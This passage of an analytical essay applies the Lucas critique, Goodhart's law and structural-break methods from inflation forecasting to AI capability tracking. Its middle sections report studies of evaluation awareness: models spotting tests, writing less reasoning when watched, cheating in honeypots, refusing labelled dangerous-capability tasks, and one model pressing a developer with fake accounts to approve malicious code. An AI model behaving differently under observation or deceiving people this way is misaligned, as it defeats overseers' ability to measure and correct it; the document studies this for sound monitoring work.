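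Public data are therefore enough to check the revenue forecast and nearly enough to check the forecast of total compute, but they can't answer three other questions. Developers hold the records that would show how large the biggest training runs were. To find out how much of the SWE-bench shortfall came from the test set-up, an independent team would need to retest the 2025 models under one fixed set-up while those models are still available to run. How far AI was speeding up research when the forecast was made may never be known, unless someone measured it properly at the time.

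## The Lucas critique, and what happens when people or AI models respond to measurement

Both the Fed staff and the Bank of England traced part of their errors to relationships that no longer worked as their models assumed. A relationship can change because people adapt to the policy built on it. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used this observation to criticize the way economists then advised governments. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique.

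### Lucas's argument

By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to compare policies. In Lucas's notation, such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\, x_t,\, \theta,\, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* stands for variables set outside the model (tax rates, for example), and ε is a random shock. θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, they put the planned values of *x* into the equation, keep θ unchanged and calculate the resulting values of *y*.

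Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A household that thinks a tax cut will last spends more of it than one that expects it to end next year. A new policy changes what people expect, so it changes θ. Lucas therefore treated a policy as a rule with its own parameters, λ, and replaced θ with θ(λ). Past data can be used to estimate θ only under the rules that applied at the time. A simulation that combines a new rule with the old θ can be badly wrong even if the model has forecast well for years.

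One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of the credit's effect assumed that firms expected every change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions means it to be temporary, and firms that know this will invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that introducing a frequent but always brief credit would raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five years, the ratio was roughly 4.5, though he thought treating delays more realistically would lower it somewhat.

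Lucas thought forecasters did well in the short run because they ignored the theory behind their own models. They left out data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors all had the same sign. These habits let them track a drifting θ without explaining why it drifted. He concluded that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies.

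### A worked example

Suppose that inflation follows this rule, with everything in per cent:

$$\text{inflation} = \text{expected inflation} + 0.5 \times (5 - \text{unemployment})$$

For years the central bank has kept inflation close to 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Economists who study those years will estimate that inflation equals 4.5 minus half the unemployment rate. This fits perfectly, but the 4.5 includes the expected 2%, and the equation doesn't show this. The government asks what would happen if it held unemployment at 3% for good. The equation predicts 3% inflation every year, which looks like a small increase in exchange for so many jobs.

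Now suppose that under the new policy people start to expect whatever inflation was last year.

| Year of 3% unemployment | Inflation if people still expect 2% | Inflation if people expect last year's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |

The first-year forecast is right either way, so a good one-year record doesn't show whether later forecasts will be wrong. More data from the calm years wouldn't have helped, because expectations never changed in those years. Ending the policy doesn't bring inflation back down. If unemployment returns to 5% after the third year, inflation stays at 5%, and lowering it to 2% takes three years of 7% unemployment.

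The people in this example learn slowly, since every year inflation is a point higher than they expect. Lucas had in mind people who understand the policy. Their inflation forecasts would be right on average, so by the equation unemployment would average 5%. The government could not hold it at 3% at any rate of inflation.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, which is close to Lucas's point. Most people now quote a narrower version, in which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Below, "Goodhart's law" refers to this narrower version, which describes a different fault from the Lucas critique.

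In the worked example, the official figures for unemployment and inflation are correct throughout, and the prediction fails because people change how they form expectations. A Goodhart failure would occur if the government promised 3% unemployment and reached it by moving jobless people onto training courses, so that they no longer counted as unemployed. The figure would fall to 3%, but the labour market would be as slack as before and inflation would stay at 2%.

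In the earlier breakdown of AI forecast errors, a Lucas failure counts as a wrong relation and a Goodhart failure as a wrong measurement. A better measure would fix a Goodhart failure but not a Lucas failure, because the forecaster would still be applying an outdated relation to accurate data.

### Was 2021 a Lucas case?

Read strictly, the Lucas critique applies only when people notice a change of policy and adapt to it. The Fed made a change that could have qualified in August 2020, when it announced that, after periods of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. If households and firms had concluded that the Fed would now tolerate high inflation, their long-run expectations would have risen and the old Phillips curve would have failed much as Lucas described.

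The evidence is mostly against this. Peneva and colleagues report that some measures of long-run expectations rose modestly between 2020 and 2022 but generally stayed within the range of the previous two decades.

The small rise in unemployment as inflation came down also suggests that inflation expectations had stayed anchored. In July 2022, Fed staff predicted that inflation would fall by 4.9 percentage points from its June peak by the end of 2024, while unemployment rose by only 0.8 points. Inflation fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5. In the worked example, if people expected inflation to match last year's and nothing else pushed prices down, a fall of 4.5 points would require three years of 8% unemployment. The comparison is rough, because the example's numbers are invented and recovering supply chains also helped bring down actual inflation.

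Peneva and colleagues find no strong evidence that the inflation process has fundamentally changed, but they are less sure about small changes. From December 2021, the staff let their estimate of underlying inflation rise with actual inflation as a hedge, which at its peak added about half a percentage point to projected inflation. Two years later, the staff returned to a constant estimate, but set it at 2.0%, up from 1.7% before the pandemic. Peneva and colleagues say it will take years to find out whether underlying inflation has changed.

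The timing of the 2021 inflation also doesn't fit the Lucas critique. Lucas wrote that Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of his day, but then missed the upward shift that this inflation caused. In 2021 the models missed the first phase, and in the United States most of the later shift never came.

A looser reading of the Lucas critique fits better, since θ in Lucas's equations depends on the shocks people face as well as on policy. Peneva and colleagues think that a run of large cost increases may have led firms to reset their prices more often, and they cite Montag and Villar (2023), which found a large increase in the frequency of price rises. Firms that reprice more often pass on costs faster, so an equation estimated in calm years will understate their response. That is a change in how firms make decisions, although monetary policy didn't cause it.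 The British case is closer still to the critique, because the Bank of England attributes the persistent inflation there mainly to higher inflation expectations.

Bernanke nevertheless recommended that the Bank use models that do not assume anchored expectations. This is compatible with the Fed staff's finding. The staff assumed that expectations would stay anchored because the Fed would do whatever was needed to keep them anchored, and the Fed then raised interest rates sharply. That assumption was sound for predicting what would happen, but it would be terrible for working out what would happen if the Fed left rates alone. A model like COMPASS, which fixes inflation expectations at 2%, makes leaving rates alone look safer than it is.

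So the Lucas critique explains little of the size of the 2021 errors, but it is a good criticism of the models central banks had for choosing a response.

### Developers train towards benchmarks

No published source appears to apply Lucas's argument to AI monitoring, so the comparison from here on is an inference. AI researchers usually treat the same problems as questions of test validity.

Benchmark scores are subject to Goodhart's law because they help to sell AI models, which gives developers a reason to train on similar tasks and to report results from whichever set-up works best. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR examined software fixes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Roughly half were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

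That finding doesn't show that training towards the benchmark caused the gap. Automatic tests never covered everything a maintainer cares about, and METR notes that the agents might have done better with human feedback. For monitoring, it matters more whether the share of passing fixes that maintainers would accept is stable. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 80%. If maintainers would accept half of the passing fixes both times, useful output also doubles, from 20% to 40%, and the benchmark shows the correct trend. If the share they would accept falls from a half to a quarter, useful output stays at 20%. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask the maintainers again for each generation of models.

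A serious objection to this worry is that many measured gains are real whatever the motive behind them. A student who studies only to pass an exam still learns something. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this objection in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on one behaviour at a time and tried to raise the model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once.

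The gains extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents had trained towards, which should not have happened if Goodhart's law held without exception. The best methods improved results on another benchmark and in longer behavioural audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours.

The same design can measure the size of the problem. If a model's score rises by 20 points on the targeted benchmark and by 15 on an equally hard benchmark of the same skill that nobody targeted, about three-quarters of the gain has carried over. The method works only while the second benchmark stays out of training, and popular benchmarks soon end up in it.

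The objection is right about most of the pressure on ordinary benchmarks, which pushes scores up. But a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, so the commercial pressure is towards a low score. Even if the gains that such a test records are real, it may miss others.

### Models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Inflation statistics have no equivalent, because a loaf of bread costs the same whether or not a statistician records the price.

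In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot, a temptation planted to see whether the model will misbehave. If a model can tell which tests are for alignment, it could behave well in them for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, and good results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

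The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in models it tested before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives figures from the work in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

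Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower, at 43%, because it counts only transcripts in which signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the shares for earlier models as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

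The two figures come from different tests, and neither measures how far the results are off. A model might suspect a test almost every time and still behave exactly as it would have if it hadn't, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. cheema also complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

How often a model mentions a test is also different from how well it could identify one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both in simulations where the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company.

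**Effects on behaviour.** Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation come closer to showing how testing affects behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. For these models, testing made behaviour look worse than it was, whereas the usual concern is that testing makes it look better.

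Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. When they told it what the evaluation was for, success rates moved substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the objective they stated was correct or wrong. The firms in Lucas's tax example similarly respond to what they believe about the rule. If they knew only that a tax credit existed, they would have little basis for deciding when to invest.

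*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found a large effect in one model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a honeypot, but in 7% when the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier tests. The result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because peralice told the model what the test measured.

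Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across most of peralice's honeypots, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. Someone who tracked only the honeypots would have been at least partly wrong to record a big improvement in honesty.

The most relevant experiment on dangerous capabilities is an older one by METR, quoted by Igor Ivanov in a post on the forum LessWrong. METR planted fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. The model was more likely to refuse a task when the label described it as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. If evaluators count such refusals as failures, they will underestimate what the model can do.

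Models can learn to recognise tests without being trained to do so. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and newer models to improve their capabilities, they reasoned more about how tasks were graded or overseen, in games as well as in evaluations. The comparison with Lucas is weaker here. The households and firms in his argument change their behaviour because they benefit from doing so, and an economist who knows their aims can work out what they will do. Researchers don't know what a model is aiming for when it behaves differently in a test, or whether it has an aim at all.

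It is also hard to tell whether a model behaves better or has just become better at recognising tests. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Fed staff had similar trouble telling whether the Phillips curve had shifted or steepened. In both cases, the two explanations fit the past about equally well but lead to different forecasts.

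Unlike economists, AI researchers can address this problem by running the same model again with one thing changed. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests fell to zero. Researchers then partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test, and the rate rose to about 8%.

### Thresholds and published forecasts

Developers and governments can also respond to measurement by changing what they do when a threshold comes close or someone publishes a forecast. There is much less evidence on this than on models' behaviour, and most of what follows is about incentives.

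Limits based on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed, would create a situation much like the one the Lucas critique describes. Developers now want loss to be as low as possible, and researchers can study how it relates to what finished models can do. Under a binding limit, a developer would have a reason to stop lowering loss and put the effort into reinforcement learning, which isn't reflected in pretraining loss. The loss measurements would still be accurate, but a relationship estimated before the limit existed would understate the capability of models just short of the limit.

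Developers have an incentive to respond similarly to a training-compute threshold, by keeping their models below it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below California's threshold, but this isn't evidence of avoidance, because better algorithms alone could explain it.

Companies can also change the rule. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and anyone whose forecast assumed a pause at a given capability level had to redo it. Outsiders can't establish whether an approaching threshold influenced the rewrite.

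Governments may change their tests. After AI agents took action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, AISI paused the riskiest ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its testing, the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. An incident rather than a threshold prompted these changes, but they still affect the record of test results. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so if scores drop after the change, the new restrictions may be the reason.

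A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. When a central bank forecasts inflation above target, investors expect higher interest rates. Higher rates bring inflation down, which helps make the forecast wrong. A warning about AI could likewise help prevent what it predicts.

Take an invented case. Without any warning, the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack next year is 30%. Publishing a forecast makes companies strengthen their defences, and the higher the published probability *p*, the more they do. The true probability *q* is then

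$$q = 0.30 - 0.5\,p$$

If the forecaster publishes 30%, the true probability drops to 15%, half the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 15%, companies do less and the true probability is 22.5%. Only a forecast of 20% matches the true probability. Finding it requires knowing how strongly people will react, and nobody has measured that for AI. Publishing a forecast may even make the outcome more likely, since a forecast of rapid progress can attract investment that speeds progress up.

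Publishing the forecast with its conditions is easier, for example "a 30% chance of an attack if defences stay as they are". Central banks do this when they state their conditioning assumptions, and it lets people grade the forecast fairly later. If companies rebuild their defences and no attack happens, that is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

### Looking for something that stays fixed

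The standard remedy for the Lucas critique is to build a model from things that policy does not change, usually people's preferences and the available technology, and to work out how people would behave under each policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposed an early way to do this with existing models, by letting expectations adjust to each policy in simulations of different rates of money growth.

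Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon found that the remedy is open to the same objection it was meant to answer. Governments have reasons for changing policy, and people who understand those reasons will expect the change, so an economist can't treat it as a surprise. Grossman starts from this finding in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* and proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well.

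Modelling individual choices, as the remedy prescribes, can still fail if the model holds the wrong things fixed. COMPASS's builders modelled individual choices but held long-run expectations fixed, even though Lucas said expectations would change.

For AI, training compute is an obvious candidate, because the number of operations is hard to fake. But although the unit of measurement stays fixed, the capability that a given amount of compute produces changes with every new technique. Lucas noted in passing that technological change also shifts economic relationships, even when no one is adapting to a policy.

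Success at the dangerous task itself is a better candidate. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in well-defended software, or a novice using it completes laboratory work that similar novices can't, the result means much the same regardless of what the developer wanted or the model believed. Evaluators still have to rule out leaked answers and luck. As with any capability test, a failure is much weaker evidence than a success.

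Researchers could also measure the response to testing directly. Lucas thought economists should estimate θ(λ), the way behaviour changes as the rules change. This is very hard for an economy, because countries seldom change their policy rules and never do so as a controlled experiment. It is fairly easy for an AI model. Hsu and Arnesen, peralice and METR all did a version of it by changing what they told the model and measuring how its behaviour changed. But the sentence that cut cheating by four percentage points in Fable 5.1 cut it by 27 in Fable 5.2, so evaluators would need a new estimate for every model. They would also learn only about beliefs that they can make the model hold.

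Lucas argued that people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they and the forecaster understand it in the same way, so he advised governments to prefer rules that they have announced and explained. For AI developers, this suggests stating in advance which test result triggers which safeguard, but not publishing the test questions, because that would invite training towards them. Schools similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the exam paper secret.

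Keeping the questions secret won't stop a model from noticing that a setting looks artificial, so evaluators need to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluations and production. This works for everyday behaviour, which gives evaluators many examples to observe, but they can't rely on it for help with a biological weapon, because they hope no real case will ever occur.

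## Detecting structural breaks in inflation and in AI progress

The Lucas critique deals with relationships that change because people adapt to a policy, but relationships also change for other reasons, such as a pandemic or a new way of training AI models. Economists call a lasting change in the level, slope or form of a relationship a structural break. Forecasters who miss a break keep making errors in the same direction, but if they treat every unusual reading as a break, they will throw away good models.

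### Level shifts, slope changes and curves

A hypothetical index stands at 100 and has been rising by one point a month. The next reading is 103, two points above trend. At least four explanations fit, and they lead to very different forecasts.

| Explanation | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: the reading was a fluke | 103 | 102 | 106 | 112 |
| Level shift: two points higher for good, then the old pace | 103 | 104 | 108 | 114 |
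| Slope change: three points a month from now on | 103 | 106 | 118 | 136 |
| Curve: each month's gain is two points larger than the last | 103 | 108 | 148 | 268 |

With perfectly clean data, the second reading would be enough to tell whether a structural break had occurred, but it takes much longer when readings are often off by two or three points.

What looks like a structural break can be a curve in a stable relationship. The Phillips curve may always have been steep at very low unemployment, which the economy rarely reached. Forecasters who fitted a straight line to the flat part would then mistake the steep part for a break when the economy got there.

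With only one episode to study, Fed staff could not tell a steeper Phillips curve from one that had moved up while unemployment was low. They could separate the two by measuring the supply shocks and subtracting their effect, but Peneva and colleagues find the available measures poor. One study's measure of supply disruption gets 95% of its variation from energy and used-car prices. Another study counts Google searches for "shortages", which barely varied before the pandemic. A third controls only for import, food and energy prices, so it may attribute the effects of every other disruption to the curve.

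### Why level shifts do the most damage

Michael Clements and David Hendry sorted forecast errors by cause in a 1998 book and traced most systematic forecast failure to level shifts. A simple model shows why. Suppose a variable *y* fluctuates around a mean μ and closes part of the gap each period:

$$y_t = \mu + \rho\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

The forecast for *h* periods after period *T* is μ + ρʰ(y_T − μ). If the mean has moved to μ* without the forecaster noticing, the average forecast error is

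$$(1-\rho^h)(\mu^* - \mu)$$

If ρ is 0.5 and the mean has moved from 2 to 5, forecasts are too low by 1.5 points one period ahead and by almost 3 points far ahead. New data don't reduce this error because y_T has dropped out of the expression. Even when *y* has settled at 5, the model keeps predicting a return towards 2.

Now suppose that the mean stays the same and persistence changes from ρ to ρ*. The average error is (ρ*ʰ − ρʰ)(y_T − μ), which has one sign when *y* is above its mean and the opposite sign when *y* is below it. Forecasts become less accurate, but their errors cancel over time, whereas the errors after a change in the mean keep the same sign.

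Hendry and Muellbauer's (2024) main complaint in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, a chapter of Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, is that Bernanke doesn't discuss equilibrium-correction models, which pull forecasts back towards a fixed long-run solution. Their example is Britain's fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose productivity forecasts were badly wrong for a decade. The Bank of England's COMPASS model also tends to return to an old value.

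They also object to the mathematics behind COMPASS and similar models. The people in these models forecast by averaging over possible outcomes, which gives the best forecast only if the probabilities stay the same. When a mean shifts, the model's equations shift too, and the model fails systematically until someone revises it. The Bank's previous model failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2015 the Bank's research had found that COMPASS also performed badly over that period.

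The criticism applies to simpler methods too. An autoregression estimated on years of low inflation also pulls its forecasts back towards an old average, which may partly explain why the one in the Bank's evaluation had the same 3.9-point bias as the Bank's own forecasts. DeAnne Julius, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, points out elsewhere in Aikman and Barwell's collection that other central banks presumably had newer or different models but also missed the inflation. In her view, no model estimated on past data can predict the effect of a new kind of supply shock.

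### Forecasts that follow the data

Hendry and Muellbauer propose transforming the model so that its forecasts correct quickly after a shift. The crudest version drops the mean and predicts that *y* will stay where it is. If the mean of *y* later shifts, the forecast is wrong once and then adjusts.

The drawback is that the forecast also follows noise. Suppose *y* is a constant mean plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. A forecast of the mean has an RMSE of σ. A forecast of the latest value also includes the latest noise, so its RMSE is √2 σ, or 41% higher. If the mean has shifted by δ, the old-mean forecast has an RMSE of √(σ² + δ²), so the latest value is the better forecast once the shift is larger than σ. Using the average of the last four readings reduces the extra error to 12% when the mean is stable, but the average takes four periods to reflect a shift fully.

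According to Hendry and Muellbauer, a smoothed version of this remedy would have cut the RMSE of the productivity forecasts by 75% in the decade after early 2010.

It's much less clear that following the data would have helped with inflation, which came back down, whereas productivity growth stayed low. British inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022 and about 4% a year later, so a forecaster who had expected it to stay at its latest level would have missed by almost seven points. Coroneo used this kind of no-change forecast as a benchmark, and the Bank generally beat it. Fed staff likewise did well to keep predicting that inflation would fall without a large rise in unemployment. Following the data protects well against shifts that last, but nobody knew in 2022 whether this one would.

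Extrapolations of AI progress usually start from the latest models, so they already adjust to shifts in level. The risk is a change in slope, which shows up only gradually in new scores.

### Checking inflation against its old pattern

A forecaster can also check whether the data still look like the period the model relies on. *New tools to monitor inflation in real time* (Smith and Wolman, 2024) presents a tool for this, based on price changes in more than 200 categories of American consumer spending. Monthly inflation is roughly the weighted average of those changes, and the tool records the share of spending in categories whose prices rose by less than that average.

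In a hypothetical economy with ten equally weighted categories, nine prices rise by 0.1% in one month and the tenth rises by 2.1%. In another month, all ten rise by about 0.3%, half of them slightly more and half slightly less. Inflation is 0.3% in both months, but the share of categories with below-average price increases is 90% in the first and 50% in the second.

From January 1995 to February 2020, months of high inflation usually reflected large price increases in a few categories, often petrol. A smooth curve relating inflation to the share of the basket with price changes below the average accounts for 77% of the variation in monthly inflation. The number of categories rising faster than 3% a year accounts for only 10%. A broad rise with the same average would have been unusual in that period, and the tool flags a month when inflation is above the range that the old curve allows.

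Smith and Wolman applied the tool to the pandemic years. Inflation in early 2021 was high, but price rises were concentrated in relatively few categories, so it fitted the old pattern. Price rises then spread, and inflation went well above the usual range. At the peak in mid-2022, it was about 3.75 percentage points higher, at an annual rate, than the old pattern implied. Since May 2023 it has mostly fitted the pattern again, apart from January 2024. Peneva and colleagues cite this result as a sign that the inflation process has not fundamentally changed.

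The tool's weakness is that its reading rose more slowly than core inflation and peaked a little later. In July 2021 Fed staff treated the price jumps as temporary because vehicles and travel accounted for more than 70% of the acceleration, and the tool's reading would probably have supported that view. The tool did better when inflation was falling, as its reading dropped from its peak faster than core inflation did.

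A similar approach could be useful for AI, though no source appears to propose it. When a capabilities index jumps, an analyst could check whether most benchmarks rose or only a few. Finding a baseline would be harder than it was for Smith and Wolman, who had 302 months of stable inflation, because AI benchmarks go out of date within a few years and have never had a calm period.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

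Without a calm period to compare with, researchers have to look for a break within a series that was already rising. The most careful public attempt is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

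The two indices built for the test use a standard model from educational testing. The chance that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the AI model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Fitting all the answers together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this across whole benchmarks, without assuming anything about how capability changes over time.

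Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, where *t* is time in years.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one bend, placed by the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
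| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Acceleration set by the power *p* |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Growth in proportion to what has already accumulated |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better. In a LessWrong discussion titled *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant objects that a spare parameter can always be used to hit the last point exactly. Epoch AI gets around this by grading the curves on data that they have not yet seen, in a procedure called expanding-window validation:

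1. Take only the results up to a starting date, which is June 2024 for the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Fit all eight curves to them.
3. Compare each curve's predictions with the results from the following six months.
4. Add one more result to the fitting data and repeat.
5. Rank the curves by their average error.

Epoch AI also tried other forecast horizons, from the next release to a year ahead. To test the ranking, it dropped single results or blocks of data and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best. It repeated the analysis on four versions of the data, such as only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and reached the same broad conclusions.

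Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across those three. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best.

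### How far the result goes

The test gives good grounds for rejecting constant progress on three measures, but much less evidence about which curve progress will follow next. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a growth rate. This matters because a straight line and a hyperbola can give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for 2028.

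The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models from which to estimate a separate line, and might not have thought to include one. Developers changed several other things in the same few months, including how much reinforcement learning they did and how much computing power models used to answer, so the separate line for "reasoning" models may reflect any of these changes.

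WeirdML might be an exception because recent training has not focused on its unusual conditions, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to show a change in trend. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works especially well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check. Several dangerous capabilities, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work, are also hard to check.

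Agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the capabilities index and time horizons may come from a shared measurement artefact, since people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. It also questions the scale. In the logistic model above, two equal steps in ability raise the chance of success from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, so a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on the other. Inflation avoids this problem because a percentage point is the same size at 2% as at 10%.

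Even the date of the break depends on whether the analyst lets the fitted line jump or only bend. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a 90% acceleration in the best index score in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. Its table dates the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to September 2024, five months after the first of these breaks. One explanation is that developers had already begun to use more reinforcement learning. Another is that a fitted line that can bend but not jump tends to bend too early. If a series jumps by *d* points and its slope rises by *c* points a year at the same time, the old and new lines cross *d/c* years before the jump. With a jump of three points and a slope increase of seven points a year, they cross about five months early.

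### Time horizons since 2024

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. After revising its set of tasks in early 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by 3.3, every four months by 8, and every three months by 16.

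Some people think the faster pace is temporary. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers were rapidly increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning until it matched the amount used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The comment estimates that the acceleration, if it ended soon, would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. That would be a level shift spread over many months, which looks the same as a change in slope while it is under way.

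Data from later models should have settled whether AI progress had undergone a structural break, but METR's time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, so they were least informative for the models analysts needed to measure.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has no such ceiling. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates it fell by more between February and November 2026 than in the four years before.

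Loss can be measured precisely, so there is little doubt that it fell faster, but the cause is disputed, as is whether the faster pace will continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the faster fall came from using up this backlog, and the pace should drop once it is gone.

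If gw is right, the factor of seven is also inflated, because two stagnant years made the old slope unusually flat. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year over the whole period since GPT-3.5, and the recent rate is less than four times that. gw calls the backlog explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. The criticism is reasonable, although the evidence for the backlog explanation is also circumstantial.

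When OpenAI's loss departed from its trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, MCI, did not depart from theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest this is because models differ in how well they use a long output, which loss doesn't reflect. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

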